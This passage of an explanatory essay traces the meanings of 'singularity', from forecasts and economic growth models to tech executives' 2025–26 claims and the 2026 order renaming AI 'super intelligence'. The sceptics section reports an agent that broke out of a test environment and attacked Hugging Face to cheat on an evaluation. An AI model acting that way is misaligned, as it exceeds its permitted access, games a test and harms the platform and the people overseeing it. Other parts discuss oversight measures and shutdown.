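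We can use these figures to estimate the chance of such a speed-up by 2049. There is a 50 percent chance that HLMI arrives by 2047. If it arrives in 2047, the speed-up has a 20 percent chance of happening in the remaining two years. If it arrives earlier, the chance is higher, but still below 80 percent because fewer than thirty years will have passed. The overall chance is therefore roughly between 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.8, or 10 to 40 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines an averaged forecast with medians from other people, and assumes that the chance of a speed-up within a given time after HLMI doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. Still, reporting even odds of a singularity by 2049 would overstate what the researchers believed.

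Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Researchers who agreed with him would have put HLMI near 2029, so the 2047 forecast doesn't support his timeline, although it is close to his date for the singularity.

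## Who kept the word "singularity", and its return in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Bostrom left "singularity" out of their questionnaire because of its associations. According to AISafety.info, the word is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Elsewhere, some philosophers and economists went on using it, and since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have used it to describe what they think is happening now.

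### Evidence that people stopped using it

AISafety.info gives no figures for its statement. The best support for it is that MIRI sold the name and Bostrom rejected the word "singularity" in the field's best-known book. But those were decisions by a few influential people, and others may not have followed them.

Counting how often the word appears would be of limited help. In Google Books or a collection of scientific papers, many uses would refer to black holes or mathematical functions. Searching for "technological singularity" would exclude those, but it would also miss everyone who just writes "the singularity". A news archive would include every mention of Singularity University. Any simple count would also include people who mention the word to reject the idea. A fairer test would compare how often alignment researchers wrote "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in their own voice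 before and after 2012.

Some people in or near that community kept the word. Nate Soares of MIRI still used it for the arrival of superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose chief executive avoids the term, published a story in *Import AI 458* (2026) about what a "positive singularity" might look like. By adding "positive", Clark implies that a singularity could also turn out badly.

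Journalists also kept the word. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, written thirty years after Vinge's essay, uses the phrase "Singularity-esque scenario" for what AI Impacts asked researchers about in its 2022 survey. Most specialists would describe the survey in newer terms. A third of the researchers thought the scenario likely or quite likely, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The article also quotes the computer scientist Sameer Singh, who says that the singularity is hard to study empirically without a consistent definition.

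### The philosophers' hypothesis

Philosophers reduced this problem by using "singularity" in one sense, to mean Good's intelligence explosion. David Chalmers defended the singularity in this sense in 2010, and Thorstad (2024) attacks it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad says that any singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, which grows until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and our fate depends largely on how we interact with them.

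This definition keeps the very high threshold, the feedback and the acceleration, though the acceleration is in intelligence, not the economy. The outcome must be enormous, whether good or bad, but it doesn't have to be unpredictable.

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Doubling every two years, it would still take twenty years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Most defenders of the singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a Bostrom model that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

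A good fit to past data is weak evidence that such growth will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in enough extra labour and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

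The chip example can also support the opposite conclusion. Progress continued because effort grew faster than the difficulty, and in an intelligence explosion the machines would supply the extra effort. Thorstad is right that this needs an argument, since the extra effort might not be enough, but falling productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

### The economists' equation

Economists have a simple way to express this contest between effort and difficulty. In Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, singularities appear as an idea from the "machine-intelligence community" that economists should examine. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes their model, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how much capability it already has. One way to write this is:

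dA/dt = g × A^(1 + φ)

Here *A* is the level of capability, set to 1 today, and dA/dt is how much it increases per year. The number *g* is today's growth rate. The important number is φ (phi), which determines whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls as capability rises. If φ is zero, it stays constant, which gives an ordinary exponential. If φ is positive, the growth rate itself keeps rising. With growth of 5 percent a year at the start, the three cases compare as follows:

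| φ | Level after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | Infinite |

In the last row, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The level after *t* years is 1/(1 − 0.05*t*), which has no finite value at *t* = 20, just as 1/*x* has none at *x* = 0. This curve therefore has a singularity in the original mathematical sense, unlike Kurzweil's exponential.

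If φ is positive, the date is 1/(φ × *g*) years away, which can still be a long time. With φ = 0.1 and *g* at the same 5 percent, it is 200 years. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips is a reason to expect a low φ, but machines that do research are a reason to expect a higher one.

Economists also have a name for a milder case, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. Following Aghion and his co-authors, Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I growth explosion". It would happen, for example, if the growth rate rose by one percentage point every decade forever. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is the stricter economic meaning of "singularity". Aghion and his co-authors refer readers to William Nordhaus (2015) for a detailed economic discussion of the prospects for a singularity.

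Nobody expects infinite output. The date means only that something the equation leaves out must become important before then. Aghion and his co-authors suggest one possibility, that growth depends less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such things "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will raise American growth above the roughly 2 percent a year it has averaged for 150 years.

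The economists' singularity keeps acceleration and a general form of feedback, because growth depends on the level already reached. It doesn't require machines that surpass humans or redesign themselves, since the equation would be the same if *A* measured the output of steam engines. It also doesn't specify what becomes of humanity. It keeps unpredictability only in a limited sense, because the model gives an exact figure for every day before the singularity and stops working only at that point, where Vinge thought we would have to discard our models.

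By this definition, nobody could report from inside a singularity, because output is finite on every day before the date and the equation gives no value afterwards. The executives who revived the word must therefore mean something else.

### Altman: past the event horizon

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that we were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. But he described superintelligence as close, not yet built. On his account, the singularity is a process that begins before machines surpass us.

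He supported the claim with several feedback loops. Scientists already said that AI made them two or three times as productive, and some of their work went into improving AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people were still doing much of the work. In a second loop, valuable AI paid for more data centres. Later, robots could build more robots and the factories that supply them. Even if people had to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might then run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip production.

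Altman also brought back Kurzweil's themes. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He assumed that some people would connect themselves to machines.

His main argument for a gentle singularity is that progress follows one smooth curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks like that from every point, so, as with Kurzweil's "knee", the shape gives no reason to think that we passed any threshold in 2025. The argument is even harder to reconcile with his remark on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment", because a curve that looks the same from every point has no special moment.

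*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman recalled in the podcast how he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch a decade earlier without expecting to see it. He was now thinking about what came next for the first time in more than ten years. He said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be hugely positive. These remarks explain why he was excited, but they don't define "singularity".

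### Musk: a point of no return

Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January 2026. He said "we have entered the technological singularity" on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by Singularity University co-founder Peter Diamandis. According to LaPresse (2026), he described it as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially, surpasses human intelligence and leads to extraordinary abundance. His AI company, xAI, had just closed a $20 billion funding round.

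This is closer to a definition than anything in Altman's essay, but Musk's other statements don't fit it. At Davos the same month, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. If the singularity includes surpassing human intelligence, as he had told Diamandis, it hadn't yet happened. In early February, according to Ma's *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026), he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to each other, the beginning of the singularity. Agents can exchange messages without being superhuman or improving themselves, so Moltbook fits neither Good's idea nor Musk's own.

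In the summer, he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that we were in the singularity. The statements might be consistent if the singularity starts when AI is superhuman at many things, and AI becomes smarter than any human later. But chess programs were superhuman long before 2026, so he would have to say how many things AI must be superhuman at for the singularity to have started.

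### Hassabis: the foothills

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose his words more carefully. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we were in the "foothills of the singularity". Semafor reports that he and his colleagues had debated the line, and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thought. A few days later, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) transcribes, he expanded on the line, saying he thinks that in ten years we will realise we were standing in the foothills in 2026.

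Hassabis uses "AGI" for the technology, which he expects in 2030, give or take a year, and "singularity" for the new human era around its arrival. This distinction is useful, and it addresses Ladish's complaint that "intelligence explosion" refers to a process when he wanted a word for the outcome. Kurzweil also defined the singularity as a period, but he put it much later than human-level machines. Hassabis's version resembles transformative AI in scale, since he expects ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, over a decade instead of a century.

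He told Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that we are seeing "soft self-improvement", because coding agents make engineers much more productive. He doesn't claim that machines already improve themselves. He also said he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. At Stanford he complained that economists still ask where AI appears in GDP.

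So Hassabis had a public purpose in choosing a dramatic word. His forecast can still be sincere, but the word reflects how urgently he wants people to act as well as what he expects.

### Amodei: the exponential

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the exception. In a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* that the website Brothers Judd reproduces, he takes "the Singularity" to mean that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and says that this extreme view seems false to him. This is the fastest meaning of the word. Vinge had wondered whether the change might take a day or two, but Kurzweil allowed decades. Someone who rejects only the speed can still accept the threshold and the feedback.

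Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power. If they hold for another year or two, he expects what he calls "powerful AI". His evidence is that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He adds that AI that builds better AI might "supercharge" economic growth further, but his forecast starts from the scaling trend.

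His term also has problems. An exponential describes growth in a measurable quantity, but "general cognitive capabilities" have no agreed unit. A scaling law relates capability to computing power rather than time, so it gives a date only if companies keep buying more computing power. Growth can also follow a curve for decades and then slow, as population growth did. Still, people are more likely to look at data if the term is "exponential" than if it is "singularity", which leads them to ask whether it has arrived.

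The two terms also differ on predictability. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that the underlying technology's exponential progress had gone about as he expected. Someone who accepted Vinge's strong version of unpredictability could say this only about the period before the singularity.

### Can one describe it from the inside?

The statements of the four executives compare as follows on the five claims:

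| Claim | Altman | Musk | Hassabis | Amodei's "exponential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Superintelligence is close | Passed in many areas, fully by 2027 | AGI around 2030 | "Powerful AI" in a year or two if trends hold |
| Feedback | Has begun in "larval" form | Not part of his definition | Only "soft" so far | May speed things up |
| Acceleration | Yes, along a smooth curve | Yes | Ten times as fast as the industrial revolution | Yes, the central claim |
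| Unpredictability | Only about discoveries | Largely replaced by irreversibility | The outcome is uncertain | Capabilities follow a trend; effects are less clear |
| Outcome | Abundance and a slow merger | Abundance, with dangers | Undecided | Undecided |

Vinge thought the singularity would be unpredictable because minds far superior to ours would be making the decisions. Altman says we are already in the singularity, which could be compatible with being unable to see ahead, but he also says that such minds don't exist yet. His singularity therefore starts in the period that Vinge thought we could still forecast, and Altman does forecast it. He writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He finds only the discoveries we will have made by 2035 hard to imagine.

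The phrase "event horizon" changed in the same way. Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so outsiders can't see what happens there. Vinge's followers used the phrase to describe what we can't know. Musk uses it to describe what we can't reverse, and calls the singularity a "point of no return". Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, gives the phrase a third sense, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Musk's version adds a claim that isn't among the five, that we can no longer turn back. This claim needs an argument, and the fact that an AI improves itself isn't enough, because people might still switch it off.

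The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a different limit in Popular Science. He says that AI research moves so fast that experts no longer know the state of the art. Better summaries could help experts keep up with current research, but not predict what a far superior mind will do.

### The sceptics

In July 2026, around the time of these announcements, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, whether this proved Altman right. Jackson agreed that a singularity would involve AI escaping control, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

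Jackson sets a stricter test than Good or Vinge by requiring independent goals. A machine that rapidly redesigned itself on human orders would start an intelligence explosion without choosing its own goals. Even without that requirement, the incident is poor evidence for a singularity, because breaking into a computer system doesn't make the next model better.

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the speakers has defined the term, as far as he knows. The complaint is fair to Altman but less fair to Hassabis, who had explained his meaning in May. Marcus then tries several definitions himself. He argues that we haven't reached an age of abundance, people haven't merged with machines, and AI can't do everything the best experts can. He adds that some companies that replaced staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. He also argues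 that technology hasn't escaped human control, since "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to".

Most of Marcus's argument is convincing, because the speakers put superintelligence and abundance in the future. His last point, that people can still shut AI off, is less secure. He says greed is the main reason nobody does, and if greed is strong enough, being able to stop doesn't help much. He also leaves out the definition that suits the speakers best, a feedback loop that has started but is not complete. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* uses roughly this definition, calling the singularity the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, but it adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. By that definition, the dispute is about how much of the loop machines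 must handle for it to count as the singularity.

Other critics suspect a sales pitch. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reads Altman's essay as claiming that AI is "all upside". That is an overstatement, since he mentions whole classes of jobs disappearing and puts alignment first among the problems to solve. Electrek (2026) makes a stronger case against Musk, who predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive. His record is a reason to discount his announcements, but it isn't evidence about AI itself. Even Hassabis suggested that people in the industry might have ulterior motives for some of their messaging, such as raising money.

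In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a singularity may be coming but denies that it will be gentle. He argues that Altman's examples of people loving their families and swimming in lakes show only that Altman expects us to be alive, since people did both in 1000 BC. He also considers past adaptation a poor guide, because earlier tools left humans as the most capable agents. As for the merger, he notes that teams of humans and computers beat computers at chess for a while, but then the humans stopped adding anything. If other work goes the same way, employers will have no reason to want humans on those teams.

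Altman would presumably reply that daily life has changed little so far. Mowshowitz calls this the calm before the storm, and he is right that we can't learn much from a quiet start, since both the gentle and the violent versions of the singularity would begin slowly.

Marcus finds Hassabis's "foothills" claim safer than the others. It is also harder to check, because Hassabis predicted only what we would realise ten years later, so nobody can prove him wrong before 2036.

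## The US government renames AI "super intelligence"

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch of the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) with "super intelligence" (SI). The order applies the new name to every system that federal law already called AI, including simple ones such as spam filters.

### Trump's case against "artificial"

Trump had objected to the word "artificial" at least a year earlier. Worthy News' *Trump Unveils Bold AI Action Plan to Cement U.S. Dominance* reports that he told a technology summit in July 2025 that AI was not artificial but genius. His administration had just published a strategy with the old name in its title, *America's AI Action Plan*.

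In September 2026, Trump ran several polls on Truth Social, his social network, asking his followers for a new name. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them, but Trump chose "super". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He said all United States documents would use the "much more accurate" word "super" from then on, and he hoped the rest of the world would do the same.

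He has a point about "artificial", which can mean either "made by people", as in artificial light, or "imitation", as in artificial flowers. Someone who hears "artificial intelligence" in the second sense may conclude that the machine only imitates thinking. "Machine intelligence", which MIRI had put in its name in 2013, avoids this problem without implying that machines are better than we are.

In the same speech, Trump said the technology would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", which is almost Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Karnofsky used the comparison to explain why a funder should worry about the risks, while Trump used it to explain why he would encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Trump said "we have to be careful", but also compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to what he called the climate change hoax.

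AI was already unpopular when the government renamed it. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The article presents the renaming as an attempt to change such attitudes. But a new name could do little about the complaints themselves, which include rising electricity prices and lost jobs.

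### What the order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", but does not explain what this would involve.

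The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, and agencies needn't alter regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents already issued. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. It still advises companies to think about their wording when they write to an agency, because of the promise not to acknowledge "AI". When they cite an existing law or contract, they may want to keep the term it uses.

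Trump's main reason in the order is that American technology now far exceeds what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years ago. The White House argued in a fact sheet that the old name implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence", while today's systems open up new forms of human creativity (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). According to a fuller Russian translation in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, the new name is also supposed to keep agencies focused on expanding what the technology can do and where people use it.

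The order's historical claim is doubtful. Good described his ultraintelligent machine in 1965, only about nine years after the field got its name, and the frontier systems of 2026, though impressive, don't exceed what he described. The order also bases the new name on the abilities of "frontier systems", the most advanced models, but applies it to all the others too.

### A spam filter is super intelligence

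For its definition, the order points to section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. The provision comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That was almost two years before ChatGPT, so Congress can't have written it with today's frontier systems in mind. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises it, the definition covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions:

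- for a given set of objectives that people have defined, and
- in a way that influences a real or virtual environment.

A spam filter meets this definition. People give it the objective of catching junk mail, it predicts which messages are junk, and it changes what appears in the inbox. A chess program also qualifies, because it decides on moves in a game that people want it to win. The definition sets no minimum level of performance, so it covers spam filters that work badly.

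Bostrom's "superintelligence" requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain of interest. In *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the journalist John Croxton described Trump's plan as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". Walker made the same objection on the day of the UN speech and noted that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept. The order resolves this for official purposes, because its definition takes only the name from the existing concept.

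Writing the name as two words does little to prevent confusion. "Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same in a speech or a telephone poll, and the Russian translation of the fact sheet uses a single word.

The definition requires objectives that humans have defined, so it may leave out some of the machines that people worried about when they used the older term. If a machine greatly exceeded us in everything and came to pursue its own goals, a lawyer could argue that it no longer fitted the definition. It is odd that the most powerful machine imaginable could be in doubt when the spam filter qualifies. The machine is probably still covered, though, since its developers gave it objectives to begin with and it can still work towards objectives that people set.

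Under the order, "super intelligence" implies none of the five claims people once made with "singularity". A system can qualify without surpassing anyone, improving itself or its successors, or speeding up the economy, and it can qualify even if everyone knows exactly how it works. The term also doesn't imply any particular outcome for humanity.

This is unsurprising, because the order replaces the term "AI", whose statutory meaning contained none of the five claims either. Trump added the word "super", which suggests that the system is better than something, presumably humans. The order reinforces that impression with remarks about "limitless opportunities", but an agency doesn't have to show that a system is better than anyone at anything before calling it SI.

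### The missing definition

Trump seems to have treated the borrowed definition as temporary. He gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of SI. Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing definition of AI, and suggest changes to other laws that use the term. The proposal goes to the president, and only Congress could then enact it.

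The new definition is hard to write because it must also reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. If Kratsios wrote a demanding definition that covered only frontier systems, a spam filter would no longer be SI, but the order would still bar agencies from calling it AI, so they would have no name for it. If he kept the definition broad enough to include the spam filter, it would not reflect those capabilities. He could avoid this problem by using one term for the whole field and another for its most advanced systems, which is roughly how "AI" and "superintelligence" were used before the order.

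Mondaq expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The speech covered economic growth, scientific discovery, model testing and the danger that new international bodies might hold back innovation. These policy topics don't help much in deciding which systems count as "super intelligence".

The 60 days ended on Saturday 28 November. Trump posted about super intelligence that day, but not about the proposed definition. He complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and announced that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) covers the announcement without mentioning a proposed definition. Arnold & Porter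 had noted that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, so outsiders might not be able to tell a confidential draft from a missed deadline.

The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so a rule from it would be the first to apply outside the government. The Straits Times describes several ways the SEC could act. It could define the term and tell companies that similar terms would mislead investors. Its staff could issue guidance and question companies whose filings use the old name. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge the rule in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

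Trump's stated reason was that Atkins likes "ACCURACY in language". Accuracy is a poor reason for this rule, because the SEC would be requiring companies to use a term more likely to mislead investors than the one it replaced. If a company sells a program that sorts email and calls it super intelligence, an investor could easily think the program is far more capable than it is.

Free speech was the more common objection. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion of the magazine *Reason*, who saw little difference between Trump's demand and the progressive policing of language that Trump's side had criticised. Trump didn't specify in his post who would have to use the term, so it is unclear whether he meant the rule to apply to broadcasters like Bream.

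### A narrower meaning, signed the same day

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, which he called "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

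1. They monitor what their models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. The companies also have to stop models from hacking or getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
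3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

The promise about hacking would have sounded like science fiction a few years before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

These commitments, such as hiring an auditor to look for biological weapons risks, make sense only for advanced systems. Arnold & Porter quote the Accord's statement that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers, whether or not it signed. On 29 September Trump signed two documents with "Super Intelligence" in the title, but one covers all AI and the Accord covers only the small part that might be dangerous. The Accord's subject is closer to what risk researchers mean by superintelligence, although frontier models don't have to reach Bostrom's threshold either.

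The Accord may matter more than the order, even though it is voluntary. Arnold & Porter explain that a company that breaks a public promise can face claims of deceptive practices, and that customers or insurers may start to expect the same controls from companies that never signed. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If that happens, legislators will have to specify which systems the law covers, and the order's definition of SI would be far too broad.

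### Who uses the new name

Federal agencies quickly began switching to the new term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. Trump had called for an interagency "AI Force" in September, and on 4 October he announced it as the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

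The government also started calling its own products SI. America.gov, a website Trump presented on the day of the order, lets people ask about public services in plain language. MeriTalk reports that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and should later handle passport renewals and Medicare enrolment. The service is useful, and its models are far more capable than a spam filter, but helping someone renew a passport does not require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

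The White House has gone further than the order requires. Its *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page still had a menu link called "Lead the World in AI". By December the linked page was headed *Lead the World in SI*, and it credited the administration with "America's SI Action Plan", the July 2025 plan that had "AI" in its title. The order doesn't require agencies to change historical documents, but it doesn't stop them from referring to those documents by new names. A reader who looks for a 2025 plan with "SI" in the title won't find one.

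Searching federal records for material on AI has become less reliable. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a document that never mentions artificial intelligence may be using the new name. Counting words to measure interest in an idea has also become less reliable, because mentions of "super intelligence" in government documents should jump after September 2026 even if officials think no more about superhuman machines than before.

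The name has caught on less outside the government. Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times, which found it unclear how far other technology leaders would follow. Musk was the president's guest, so this is weak evidence that he or his company prefers the term. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and called his own term "highly accepted". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* concludes that the term has not been accepted. The law firms that explain the order to their clients mostly still write "AI", because state laws and international standards use it. A company may now have to deal with an "SI" document from a federal agency and an "AI" law from a state about the same product.

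### One bill, two readings

The difference between the order's meaning and the older one matters most when somebody wants to legislate. Imagine a bill that bans the development of superintelligence, and defines it in nearly the same words as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, as artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Reading the bill first with its own definition and then with the order's gives very different results:

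| System | Under the bill's definition | Under the order's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Allowed | Banned |
| The America.gov assistant | Allowed | Banned |
| A machine that is superb at AI research and poor at everything else | Allowed | Banned |
| A machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, with objectives people gave it | Banned | Banned |
| The same machine, after it has adopted goals of its own | Banned | Probably banned, but open to argument |

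A bill that only required the government to evaluate a superintelligence before its release would have a milder version of the same problem. Officials might have nothing to test for years under the bill's own definition, but if the order's definition replaced it, they would have to test every spam filter and chess program in the country before anyone could sell it, and the few dangerous systems would wait in the same queue.

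Courts should not use the order's definition to interpret the bill. Trump adopted that definition only for the purposes of the order and "except where otherwise provided by law", so a definition that Congress writes into a statute takes precedence, and a careful one leaves little risk that a court will misread the term.

A sponsor who leaves "superintelligence" undefined in a bill has more to worry about, because a company could point to the government's own usage and argue that the word is hopelessly broad. Congress could also adopt whatever definition Kratsios proposes, and later bills might then refer to it to save time, as the order did with the definition in the 2020 Act.

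Even if the imaginary ban were well drafted, an agency would find it awkward to explain, because its guidance would have to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. The bill's definition would then read "superintelligence means super intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans". The agency could avoid this by quoting the statute, but its own explanations would still have to use nearly the same word for the thing Congress had banned and for the assistant on America.gov.

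People in the public debate have no legal definitions to rely on. A supporter of the ban who says on television that Congress should prohibit superintelligence will sound to some viewers as if she wants to shut down the website where they renew their passports. Her opponents can quote her exactly and let viewers understand the word in the government's sense.
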